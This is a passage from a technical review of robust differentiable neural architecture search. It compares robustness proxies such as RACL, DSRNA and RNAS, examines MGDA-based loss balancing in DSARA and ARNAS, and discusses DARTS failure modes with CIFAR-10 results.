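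Instead of learning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly, RACL samples them from log-normal distributions and learns the mean and spread of each. Products of log-normal variables are log-normal, and sums are approximately so. The logarithm of the whole estimate is then roughly normal, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that the search can compute. Keeping the estimate below a target $\lambda^*$ with 90% probability requires

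$$\mu + 1.28\,\sigma \le \ln \lambda^* .$$

Dong and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2$ to make the constraint convex, so the probability is no longer exactly 90%. They enforce the constraint with a penalty that grows as long as the search violates it. An operation with an uncertain share needs a lower mean to satisfy the constraint, so the search is less likely to select it.

After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 7-step PGD, the RACL network had 83.89% clean accuracy and 49.34% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 83.94% and 41.92% for PC-DARTS, the clean-accuracy search that RACL builds on. Replacing RACL's sampling with a constraint on ordinary architecture parameters lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 53.29% to 48.12%. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced clean accuracy to 78.71%, and making it ten times weaker reduced accuracy under 10-step PGD to 45.54%.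 *HERCULES* reports that the search takes about 0.5 GPU days.

RACL led DARTS by 4.4 points in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, but Mok and colleagues did not reproduce this advantage over clean search when they retrained the networks. They measured accuracies under PGD-20 of 50.62% for RACL, 50.45% for DARTS and 51.32% for P-DARTS.

### Certified bounds in DSRNA

Instead of a single stretching factor, the second proxy in DSRNA uses two linear functions of each operation's input to bound its output above and below. Weighting these bounds by the operation's share and combining them through the supernet gives lower and upper bounds on the class scores for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no attack within $\varepsilon$ can succeed, and $\varepsilon$ is a certificate for $x$.

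Hosseini and colleagues search for architectures with high certified limits. The linear functions depend on the input region, so they can be much tighter than a product of spectral norms, but they also take more computation. The search takes 4 GPU days, ten times as long as with the Jacobian norm and about as long as the original DARTS.

Even so, the certificates are small. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049, or 1.25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than a sixth of the usual attack budget of 8/255. The average for PC-DARTS-ADV, a search that adversarially perturbs its architecture parameters, was 0.0040. Certificates this small can't show whether a network is robust at 8/255.

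Hosseini and colleagues report 59.24% accuracy under AutoAttack when the search used the certified bound and 59.11% when it used the Jacobian norm, with clean accuracies of 97.42% and 97.50%. They trained these networks with a penalty on the Jacobian and no adversarial training, while RobNet, one of the methods they compared with, was adversarially trained. The results therefore mix the effects of architecture and training.

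The clean and robust accuracies reported for DSRNA are also hard to believe as properties of a single trained network. WRN-34-R, which has about 20 times as many parameters, had 85.80% clean accuracy and 53.23% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. When Qian, Huang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a DSRNA architecture in *Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining*, it had 80.98% clean accuracy and 48.85% under AutoAttack. The clean and robust figures for DSRNA may come from separate training runs, or something may have weakened the attacks.

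### RNAS: comparing features of clean and attacked images

Qian and colleagues' own method, RNAS, compares the network's internal responses to a clean image and to its attacked version. They had found that the feature maps of the two versions differ more in deeper layers, and that adversarial training reduces this difference.

RNAS measures the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. It computes the divergence for each channel at the output of a cell, then averages over channels and cells:

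$$F(\alpha) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(z^{(i,k)},\, \tilde z^{(i,k)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of cells, $N_i$ is the number of output channels in cell $i$, and $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the features of the clean and attacked images.

The search keeps $F(\alpha)$ below a limit $H$ instead of adding it to the loss. After 15 epochs in which it trains only the weights, it spends half of each epoch on an ordinary adversarial search. In the other half it moves $\alpha$ to the nearest point that satisfies the limit:

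$$\min_{\alpha_p}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\alpha-\alpha_p\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\alpha_p) \le H .$$

RNAS needs attacked images for both the weights and the architecture, so it saves little or no computation compared with direct adversarial search. It does add information from the intermediate layers. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) presents a different method, also abbreviated RNAS, that uses noisy images instead of attacked ones to shorten the search. *HERCULES* lists a version of RNAS with noisy samples at about 4.3 GPU days, so even that search takes a fair amount of computation.

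With $H = 10^{-5}$, Qian and colleagues' network had 85.16% clean accuracy, 54.85% under PGD-20 and 52.34% under AutoAttack. With the looser limit of $10^{-4}$, the figures were 84.13%, 53.48% and 50.54%. On CIFAR-100, the looser limit did better, with 28.29% under AutoAttack compared with 27.37% for the stricter one. Qian and colleagues conclude that a very strict limit makes the architecture overfit the dataset used in the search.

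The best of these results may be too high. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network from the strict search had only 45.57% accuracy, 6.8 points less than under AutoAttack. Qian and colleagues do not state the budget of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but if it was the same as AutoAttack's, the network's true robust accuracy is at most 45.57%, and the looser search found the more robust network.

### The proxies side by side

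Two papers compare several of these networks after adversarial training. The figures are for CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second:

| Network | Guide in the search | Mok and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | clean loss | 85.17% / 46.79% | 83.75% / 39.98% |
| P-DARTS | clean loss | 85.37% / 48.52% | 82.65% / 37.22% |
| RACL | Lipschitz estimate | 84.63% / 47.64% | 83.62% / 47.64% |
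| DSRNA | certified bound or Jacobian norm | not tested | 80.98% / 48.85% |
| AdvRush | curvature | 87.30% / 50.05% | 84.57% / 48.29% |
| RNAS, strict limit | feature distance | not tested | 85.16% / 52.34% |

Whether the proxies help depends mainly on which comparison's results for the clean searches are right. In the first comparison, P-DARTS is more robust than RACL and 1.5 points behind AdvRush, but in the second, P-DARTS is more than 10 points behind both.

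The first comparison is probably more reliable on this point. Qian and colleagues write that they trained all the networks with the same settings, but their clean and PGD-20 results for DARTS and PC-DARTS match those of Dong and colleagues to two decimals. Their AutoAttack result for RACL also matches that of Mok and colleagues to two decimals. So some rows probably come from earlier papers that used other training settings.

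### Testing slope and curvature on 6,466 networks

Comparing a few finished networks can't show whether a proxy ranks architectures correctly, because the search space, the optimiser and chance also affect what a search finds. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested two proxies on every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201, a small search space whose cells have six edges with five candidate operations each. Many of the $5^6$ = 15,625 combinations describe the same network, so only 6,466 are distinct.

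For each network, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which combines all the Jacobian's entries into one number. They averaged both over ten batches of 256 images, once with random initial weights and once with trained weights. They then attacked the trained networks with FGSM, PGD, the Square Attack and APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, at perturbation budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

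They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The Jacobian norm was a good predictor of how the networks ranked in robustness under FGSM and under the other attacks at small budgets. The correlation broke down at larger budgets, especially under APGD. The Hessian eigenvalue behaved similarly. Jung and colleagues consider both measures a good first approach, but one to use with caution as the perturbation grows.

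This is partly because the proxies are local. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, which is closely related to the Jacobian. APGD takes 100 steps and recomputes the gradient each time, so it can exploit parts of the loss surface that neither proxy measures.

The networks may also have differed too little in robustness to be ranked meaningfully. All 6,466 had ordinary training, which gives almost no protection at 8/255. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, seven architectures with ordinary training had accuracies of 0.00% to 1.93% under 10-step PGD, but 42% to 62% under FGSM. When nearly every network's accuracy is close to zero, small accidental differences determine the ranking, so even a perfect measure of local smoothness would correlate poorly with it.

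A proxy for robust architecture search needs to predict accuracy after adversarial training. Jung and colleagues' experiment resembles how AdvRush and DSRNA compute their proxies, since all three use weights trained on clean images. But the experiment does not measure accuracy after adversarial training, which could change how the architectures rank.

The result could be better or worse for adversarially trained networks. They still classify roughly 40% to 55% of test images correctly under attack at 8/255, so there are differences to predict. Their loss surfaces are also closer to linear, so local measures stay valid over a longer distance. But curvature may distinguish robust training from ordinary training much better than it distinguishes one robust network from another. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training improved curvature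 by more than three orders of magnitude, while its two robust models had similar curvature, slightly higher in the adversarially trained one.

Jung and colleagues did not test RACL's Lipschitz estimate, DSRNA's certified bound or RNAS's feature distance. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares proxies with accuracy after adversarial training, but the proxies come from kernel theory, not from the searches described here.

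### Proxies that need no training

All the proxies in these searches still require training a supernet. Training-free, or zero-cost, proxies score an architecture with its random initial weights, so a search can score each candidate separately in seconds, without a supernet or a gradient for $\alpha$.

Researchers first developed such proxies to predict clean accuracy. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) tested a standard collection of them on the robustness results of Jung and colleagues. Each proxy alone correlated only weakly with robust accuracy, but several together predicted it well. The collection included the number of parameters and FLOPs, which are useful baselines because a new proxy that mostly rewards larger networks adds little to a parameter count.

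Newer proxies target robustness directly. In *Zero-cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the adversarial loss that depends only on the initial weights. They report that their proxy correlates more strongly with robustness than the best existing zero-cost proxies. The same group developed DSARA and ARNAS, and had earlier argued for using the adversarial loss itself. As with the Lipschitz product, a bound on the loss can rank networks well only if it is about equally loose for all of them.

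*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced another score, the R-Score, based on a theory of linear activation in neural networks. Its search is about 20 times faster than searches that share weights in a supernet. The speedup applies only to the search. The chosen network still needs full adversarial training, which already takes more compute than a supernet search with attacks. Other training-free scores compare the features and gradients of an untrained network on clean and perturbed images, much as RNAS does with a trained one.

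A proxy's high correlation in one search space may not carry over to another. *InTrain* (2026), which proposes a training-free proxy for ordinary architecture search, notes that many existing proxies correlate inconsistently with clean accuracy across datasets and search spaces. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack, its budget and the training method, so a robustness proxy has more ways to fail when the setting changes.

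## Balancing the clean loss and the adversarial loss

Whether a search measures robustness by the adversarial loss or by a proxy, it also has to keep the clean loss low, and each step on the architecture parameters can go in only one direction. The usual solution is to add the two losses with a fixed weight λ:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L^{\text{clean}}_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) + \lambda\, L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big).$$

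Ou and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on λ. The second phase of DSARA and all of ARNAS instead use the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to compute a new weight at every step.

### What a fixed weight can miss

Nobody knows the right λ in advance. Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that finding it usually takes a compute-heavy search over many values or a rule of thumb. In robust architecture search, trying one value means running a full architecture search and then adversarially training the network it returns.

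Some solutions may also be out of reach for every λ. A network that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights is always on the Pareto front. If both losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the converse holds too, and some choice of weights leads to each point on the front. No method can then beat a well-chosen fixed weight, as Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues explain in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). But the losses of neural networks are not convex, so the front can have a dent. Take three networks with invented losses:

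| Network | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.65 | 1.25 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. B has a lower weighted sum than A only if λ is above 1.67, and a lower one than C only if λ is below 0.6. No λ meets both conditions, so no fixed weight selects B, even though it may be the best compromise.

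*SIMS* (2026) describes this weakness and a way around it that still uses a single objective. The Tchebycheff method minimises the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum. If each loss is measured as its excess over the best value in the table (0.40 and 1.00), the larger excess is 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.40 for C, so the method now selects B when the weights are equal.

MGDA addresses a different problem. Within a single search, a λ that lowers both losses at one step can raise one of them at the next, because the gradients change.

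### Deriving the MGDA step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean validation loss with respect to $\alpha$, and $h$ the gradient of the adversarial validation loss. A small step from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \eta d$ lowers the clean loss by about $\eta\, g\cdot d$ and the adversarial loss by about $\eta\, h\cdot d$. The step lowers both losses if both dot products are positive.

Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced MGDA in 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. It takes the shortest weighted average of the two gradients:

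$$d = \gamma^* g + (1-\gamma^*)\,h, \qquad \gamma^* = \arg\min_{0\le\gamma\le1} \big\|\gamma g + (1-\gamma)h\big\|^2 .$$

The squared length is a quadratic function of $\gamma$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(g-h)\cdot(\gamma g + (1-\gamma)h) = 0$, and solving for $\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma^* = \frac{(h-g)\cdot h}{\|g-h\|^2},$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

The possible averages form a straight line between the tips of $g$ and $h$, and $d$ is the point on this line closest to the origin. If $\gamma^*$ needs no clipping, $d$ is perpendicular to the line, so $g\cdot d = h\cdot d$. Since $d$ is itself a weighted average of $g$ and $h$,

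$$\|d\|^2 = \gamma^*\, g\cdot d + (1-\gamma^*)\, h\cdot d = g\cdot d = h\cdot d .$$

Both losses therefore fall by about $\eta\|d\|^2$, which is to say equally fast.

If the formula gives more than 1, clipping makes $d$ equal to $g$. This happens when $g\cdot h$ exceeds $\|g\|^2$, so a step along the clean gradient lowers the adversarial loss faster than it lowers the clean loss. If the formula gives less than 0, the roles are reversed and $d$ equals $h$. In both cases, MGDA uses only the shorter gradient because a step along it already lowers both losses.

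When $d$ is zero, no direction lowers both losses to first order, and MGDA stops. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary. With two losses, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may be far from the front, just as a point where a single loss has zero gradient may not be its minimum.

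*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) equivalently describes MGDA as choosing, among all steps of a given length, the one that makes the smallest decrease in any loss as large as possible.

### A worked step

Suppose $\alpha$ has only two components, with $g = (4, 0)$ and $h = (-2, 1)$. The gradients conflict in the first component, where the clean gradient is twice as large. With equal weights, the average is $d = (1, 0.5)$. The clean loss falls by 4 per unit of $\eta$, but the adversarial loss rises by 1.5, since $h\cdot d = -2 + 0.5 = -1.5$.

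For MGDA, $h-g = (-6, 1)$, so

$$\gamma^* = \frac{(-6)(-2) + 1\cdot 1}{36+1} = \frac{13}{37} \approx 0.35, \qquad d = \frac{13}{37}(4,0) + \frac{24}{37}(-2,1) \approx (0.108,\; 0.649).$$

Both losses now fall by 0.43 per unit of $\eta$. A fixed weight could also lower both losses, but only if the clean gradient's share were between 0.333 and 0.385, and that range changes with the gradients. However, the clean loss falls about one-ninth as fast as it does with equal weights.

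### How λ changes its meaning

ARNAS multiplies the adversarial loss by λ = 0.1 before computing the MGDA weight. This gives the adversarial loss more influence, whereas a small λ in a fixed sum would give it less. The MGDA step lowers the clean loss and λ times the adversarial loss equally fast, so the adversarial loss itself falls $1/\lambda = 10$ times as fast as the clean loss.

In the example, $\lambda h$ is (−0.2, 0.1) and $\gamma^*$ drops to 0.048:

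| Step | Direction $d$ | Fall in clean loss | Fall in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1, 0.5) | 4 | −1.5 |
| Fixed sum with λ = 0.1 | (3.8, 0.1) | 15.2 | −7.5 |
| MGDA | (0.108, 0.649) | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| MGDA with λ = 0.1 | (0.002, 0.095) | 0.009 | 0.091 |

A negative number means that the loss rises. With λ = 0.1, the fixed sum raises the adversarial loss, while MGDA lowers it ten times as fast as it lowers the clean loss.

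Clipping can further strengthen the preference for robustness. MGDA gives the clean gradient zero weight when $g\cdot h$ is at least $\lambda\|h\|^2$. If the two gradients are equally long and λ is 0.1, this happens whenever the angle between them is less than about 84 degrees. Gradients on clean and attacked copies of the same images may well be that close in direction, in which case ARNAS would minimise only the adversarial loss for much of its search. Ou and colleagues don't report the values of $\gamma^*$, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

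A method meant to remove a hand-chosen coefficient therefore still has one, and without it a user has little control over the outcome. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) cites an earlier criticism that MGDA finds only one of many Pareto-optimal solutions, which may not be the one the user needs.

The effect of λ is an instance of a known weakness of MGDA, which gives too much weight to losses with small gradients. Vári-Kakas and colleagues demonstrate this with two losses that share a minimum, one of which has a steep valley along a circle. Once MGDA reaches the bottom of the valley, that loss's gradient is close to zero, so MGDA gives it nearly all the weight and stalls while the other loss is still high. Minimizing the plain sum reaches the shared minimum after 1,201 steps, and their variant, which divides each gradient by its loss before computing the weights, reaches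 it after 265.

The same thing could happen in an architecture search. Yue and colleagues had already combined MGDA with DARTS in 2020, using the same formula for $\gamma^*$. Their two objectives for $\alpha$ were the clean validation loss and the number of parameters. The second objective is constant below a set size, so its gradient is zero. Their formula then makes the combined gradient zero too, and the search stops improving the clean loss.

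Many implementations rescale the gradients first. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sener and Koltun's original code does this. If ARNAS divided each gradient by its length, λ would cancel out, but its published formulas don't include this step.

### What Adam does to the step

Like DARTS, DSARA and ARNAS pass $d$ to Adam, an optimiser that divides each component of the step by a running estimate of that component's recent size. This division mostly removes differences in length, so it matters little that λ = 0.1 makes $d$ much shorter. However, the division also changes the direction of the step.

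Adam's first step gives every component the same size and keeps only its sign, so the direction (0.108, 0.649) becomes (1, 1). Per unit of step size, the clean loss then falls by 4, but the adversarial loss rises by 1 because $h\cdot(1,1) = -2+1$. The MGDA direction would have reduced both losses. Later steps depend on the gradient history and may be better or worse.

In *MAdam*, Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in general. Adam's rescaling cannot turn a descent direction into an ascent direction when there is a single loss, but it can when there are several, as they show in a small two-loss problem. Adam also averages over past steps, so it responds slowly when the weights on the losses change. Their remedy is to rescale the combined gradient before passing it to Adam. DSARA and ARNAS have no such correction.

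### Two phases in DSARA, one in ARNAS

DSARA runs for 30 epochs. For the first 20, it updates $\alpha$ on the adversarial loss alone. For the last 10, it computes the gradients of both losses on validation images and combines them with MGDA, without a λ. It trains the network weights on attacked images throughout, because the final network will also be trained on attacked images. ARNAS runs for 50 epochs and uses both losses in every update of $\alpha$.

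While developing DSARA, Ou and colleagues tried using both losses from the start. The validation losses fell smoothly, but the test performance was poor. They suspected general weaknesses of differentiable search, including the gap between the supernet and the final network, so they used MGDA only to fine-tune the architecture from the first phase. ARNAS uses both losses from the start, which they had advised against, and the ARNAS paper doesn't explain why this works. Its longer search, larger perturbation budget and λ could all contribute. If λ = 0.1 often switches off the clean loss, ARNAS may also be closer to DSARA's first phase than its description suggests.

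In the second phase of DSARA, MGDA can change which operation is selected only where the top candidates already have similar values of $\alpha$. The learning rate for $\alpha$ is $5\times10^{-5}$, a sixth of the rate in the first phase, and Adam moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update. With the DARTS batch size of 64, ten epochs contain about 3,900 updates, so each parameter can move by about 0.2, compared with about 2.3 in the first phase. An operation whose parameter is more than 0.4 above the next highest when the second phase begins is therefore almost certain to stay selected.

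MGDA adds little computation in this setting. In DSARA, the adversarial gradient takes eight forward and backward passes, and the clean gradient takes one more. A fixed sum of the two losses also needs that extra pass, because the clean and attacked images are different inputs. Storing two gradients takes little memory, since $\alpha$ has only about 300 components. Ou and colleagues write that ARNAS needs no extra computation because it can save and reuse the gradients. This is nearly right, but ARNAS's second-order approximation has to estimate the response of the weights separately for each loss.

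### How far the guarantee reaches

A small enough MGDA step makes neither loss worse on the single batch of validation images used to compute its gradients. A larger step can overshoot if the loss surface curves, and the losses on other images may rise even as those on the batch fall. This guarantee is much narrower than Ou and colleagues' claim that MGDA never makes either loss worse, so the second phase can improve accuracy while robustness stays at least as good as before. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) belongs to a line of research on the noisy gradients that come from using single batches.

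The two losses are also measured on the supernet with its current weights. The next update changes those weights, and discretisation and retraining later change the network itself. A lower supernet loss may well go along with higher accuracy in the final network, but MGDA can't guarantee it.

One of DSARA's results goes against the stronger claim. In the usual search space, the full method found a less robust network than a search using only the adversarial loss did.

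### The test against a plain sum

To test MGDA itself, Ou and colleagues replaced it with a plain sum of the two losses, kept the rest of DSARA and adversarially trained the resulting network:

| Loss for the architecture, new search space | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 85.23% | 53.99% |
| Both losses, plain sum in the second phase | 85.04% | 53.72% |
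| Both losses, MGDA in the second phase | 85.92% | 55.87% |

MGDA beats the plain sum of the clean and adversarial losses by 0.9 points on clean images and 2.2 points under attack. Adding the clean loss to the adversarial loss with equal weight makes no measurable difference, surprisingly not even to clean accuracy.

The lead in robustness is too large to come from the choice of test images alone. With 10,000 images, it is about three standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent, while the lead in clean accuracy is less than two. But the table has one network per row and no spread over random starts, so it can't show how much the results would change if Ou and colleagues repeated the searches. The MGDA network is also the best their method found, and they may have made fewer attempts with the plain sum.

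The two search spaces give a rough idea of that variation. Adding the MGDA phase to the adversarial search changed robust accuracy by +1.9 points in the new space and −2.2 points in the usual one, and clean accuracy by +0.7 and −0.4 points, respectively. Unless the two-phase strategy works only in the new space, this suggests that results vary by about two points between searches and that MGDA has no consistent effect. The search moves little in the second phase, which makes a large effect somewhat less likely, though even one changed operation is repeated in every copy of its cell.

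The plain sum is also only one choice of fixed weights. Ou and colleagues criticise fixed weights because results depend heavily on them, which is a good reason to try several choices before concluding that MGDA is better.

### Whether tuned fixed sums do as well

Researchers have tested MGDA against fixed sums much more thoroughly in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Sener and Koltun reported that their version of MGDA clearly outperformed all the baselines in experiments with 2 to 40 tasks. Two later studies did not find this advantage.

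Kurin and colleagues compared a plain sum with MGDA and several related methods on three image datasets and on simulated robot tasks. They gave every method standard regularisation and reported the variation between runs. No method consistently beat the plain sum, which was also among the fastest. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with MGDA.

Their explanation is that MGDA acts as a form of regularisation. It can stop at any point where two gradients oppose each other, even if the sum of the losses could still fall a long way. On CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 attributes to predict, the gradient of the summed loss was larger towards the end of training with MGDA than with the plain sum. Stopping early can reduce overfitting, but other techniques do this with less computation. In DSARA too, if long searches overfit $\alpha$ to the supernet,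 a method that makes smaller changes or stops sooner could return a better architecture even if it doesn't balance the losses better.

Xin and colleagues tested fixed weights more directly by training models to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to varying the fixed weights on the two languages' losses. The results of MGDA and the other adaptive methods all lay on the same front as those of the fixed weights, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed during training. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had much less data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once, and the adaptive methods did significantly worse.

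MGDA cut the training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. Using that extra time to train a model four times as deep instead shifted the whole front of trade-offs between the languages towards lower losses.

They also found that tuning the learning rate on a coarse grid of three values made the best result vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Even several seeds per method would therefore not be enough for the test in DSARA if one method had better-tuned settings than the other.

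These studies concern the weights of ordinary networks, whereas DSARA uses MGDA for the few hundred architecture parameters of a supernet. DSARA's two losses also come from the same task. The results may not carry over to DSARA, but because of them, anyone who claims that MGDA finds better trade-offs than a tuned weighted sum of the losses should provide evidence.

Newer work supports methods like MGDA but doesn't fully answer this criticism. Vári-Kakas and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models for four qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. On the larger model, their variant of MGDA was the only method with a statistically significant overall improvement over the starting model, by 2.3 points in wins minus losses. It beat an equal-weight sum by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the separate qualities. They did not tune the sum's weights because they saw no reason to rank the qualities,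 so a tuned sum might have done as well.

Xin and colleagues used Adam in their translation experiments, so its rescaling may have hidden some of the benefit of MGDA. Liu, Saluja and colleagues report that their correction to Adam improves results on average for every family of methods they tried. That gain is over the same methods with ordinary Adam, so it doesn't show that the corrected methods beat a well-tuned fixed sum.

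For robust architecture search, an experiment like that of Xin and colleagues would run DSARA several times with each of perhaps five fixed weights and several times with MGDA, then adversarially train every resulting network. Three runs per setting would require 18 searches and 18 adversarial trainings. Ou and colleagues report one network for one fixed weight.

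## From the supernet to a single network, and where differentiable search fails

MGDA, fixed weights and robustness proxies all guide changes to a supernet, but the supernet is not the final classifier. The network that DSARA returns is deeper and wider than the supernet, and each of its edges has a single operation. A low supernet loss is useful only if it predicts how well this network performs after adversarial training. Sometimes it doesn't, and the failure can't be detected from the loss itself.

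### What the search never tests

During the search, the operations on an edge always work together. If a convolution has a 52% share of the mixture and a skip connection has 31%, the convolution's weights learn to correct an output that already contains the unchanged input. Discretisation removes the skip connection, the operations with smaller shares on every other edge, and 6 of the 14 edges in each cell. Retraining gives the surviving operations new weights, but they were still chosen by comparing operations within the mixture, and the convolution that helps most beside a skip connection may not be the best operation on its own.

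The change in depth adds to the problem, because the best cell for a stack of 8 may not be the best for a stack of 20. P-DARTS, one of the clean-loss searches in the earlier comparisons, narrows this gap by deepening the supernet in stages. Those comparisons disagree on whether its network is more robust than the DARTS network, so it is unclear whether narrowing the gap helps robustness.

### Why skip connections gain too large a share

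Suppose an edge mixes only a skip connection and a convolution $f$ with weights $w$:

$$\bar{o}(x) = s\,x + c\,f(x; w), \qquad s + c = 1 .$$

Early in the search, $w$ is close to random, so the convolution mostly adds noise, while the skip connection passes on the earlier cells' output. Raising $s$ therefore lowers the validation loss right away. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $c$, which shrinks as $s$ grows, so the convolution learns more slowly and falls further behind.

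Skip connections also carry gradients back to the early layers. Along a chain of eight such edges, the part of the gradient that travels only through skip connections is multiplied by $s^8$. This factor is about 0.00009 for $s$ = 0.31 and about 0.017 for $s$ = 0.6, which is roughly 200 times as large. Parallel paths and normalisation layers make the real difference smaller, but a larger $s$ still makes the supernet easier to train. The final network benefits much less. An edge with only a skip connection computes nothing, and a cell made mostly of such edges has little capacity.

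In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues tested how often this happens by running DARTS unchanged in four small search spaces. ("Robustifying" here means making the search reliable, not defending against attacks.) In three of the spaces, each a subset of the original DARTS space, DARTS chose skip connections for almost every edge. A smaller space should be easier to search, so the difficulty of the task is unlikely to explain these failures.

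The fourth search space contained a separable convolution and a "noise" operation that replaces its input with random numbers. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight edges in the normal cell. Noise cannot help gradients flow, so the easier training that skip connections provide explains at most part of the failure.

### Sharp curvature in the architecture parameters

Zela and colleagues also built a search space small enough to check completely. Each cell has one intermediate node with two incoming edges and three candidate operations per edge, which gives $(3^2)^2 = 81$ combinations of a normal and a reduction cell. They trained all 81 networks beforehand, so they knew the best one. DARTS came close to it, then moved away at around epoch 40. The supernet's validation error did not rise then. The architecture parameters were overfitting the validation images, and this could not be detected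 by watching the validation loss.

The curvature of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$ did change. AdvRush penalises a different curvature, taken with respect to the pixels. Zela and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Hessian with respect to $\alpha$. Across 24 architectures from one of their search spaces, $\lambda$ had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error of the retrained network.

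Their proposed explanation is discretisation. If the search ends at a minimum $\alpha^*$, and discretisation moves the parameters by $\Delta$, then near the minimum the loss rises by at most about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

For a step of length 2, the loss rises by at most 0.2 if $\lambda$ = 0.1 and by at most 1.0 if $\lambda$ = 0.5. For comparison, giving ten classes equal probability results in a loss of 2.3. In the experiments, supernets with low curvature never lost much accuracy when they were discretised without changing the weights.

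This argument has two gaps. First, discretisation is not a small step, because the softmax gives an operation a share of exactly 100% only if its $\alpha$ is infinitely larger than the others. Second, retraining replaces the weights, so the drop in supernet accuracy can't carry over directly to the final network. High curvature is better read as a sign that the mixture depends on operations that discretisation will remove.

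A symptom can still tell a search when to stop. Zela and colleagues average $\lambda$ over five epochs and stop when the value from five epochs ago is less than 75% of the current one. If the average rises from 0.30 at epoch 25 to 0.42 at epoch 30, the ratio is 0.71, so the search stops and returns the architecture from epoch 25. The rule uses no test images. Over three runs in each space, it gave these test errors on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training:

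| Candidates on each edge | DARTS run to the end | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations, which differ by edge | 4.66 ± 0.71% | 3.05 ± 0.07% |
| Separable convolution, skip connection | 4.42 ± 0.40% | 3.41 ± 0.14% |
| Separable convolution, skip connection, zero | 4.12 ± 0.85% | 3.71 ± 1.14% |
| Separable convolution, noise | 6.95 ± 0.18% | 4.17 ± 0.21% |

The third improvement is well within the spread between runs, but the other three are clear. Stronger regularisation of the supernet's weights also lowered the curvature and led to better networks.

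Later experiments weaken the link between curvature and failure. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) adds Gaussian noise to DARTS during the search. In two of Zela and colleagues' search spaces, the eigenvalue still grew clearly, yet the networks from the last epoch did better than those from a method that adapts its regularisation to the eigenvalue. Stopping the search early gave worse networks on average. In a search on ImageNet, the noisy version found a network with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for plain DARTS. High curvature therefore does not always mean that the search has failed, and a search that always avoids it will discard some good architectures. *μDARTS* (2021) adds the variance of the network's predictions to the validation loss. The eigenvalue then rises much more slowly than in DARTS, but a low eigenvalue alone does not establish that the search is better.

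### The same failure in DSARA

DSARA's MGDA phase is short because of the same pattern. When the search used both losses from the start, the validation losses fell but test performance was poor. Ou and colleagues suspect that the causes are the depth gap and the instability that Zela and colleagues described. They return to an earlier architecture if the "testing performance degrades significantly".

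They don't explain how they assess this performance. The supernet's own accuracy would be a poor measure, since it can keep improving while the architecture gets worse. If they adversarially train each candidate for 200 epochs, a single check takes more than six times as much computation as the whole search. The curvature rule needs only a batch of validation images at each check, but none of these papers tests it on an adversarially trained supernet.

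Once lower supernet losses stop predicting a better network, MGDA's ability to lower two of them at once is no help.

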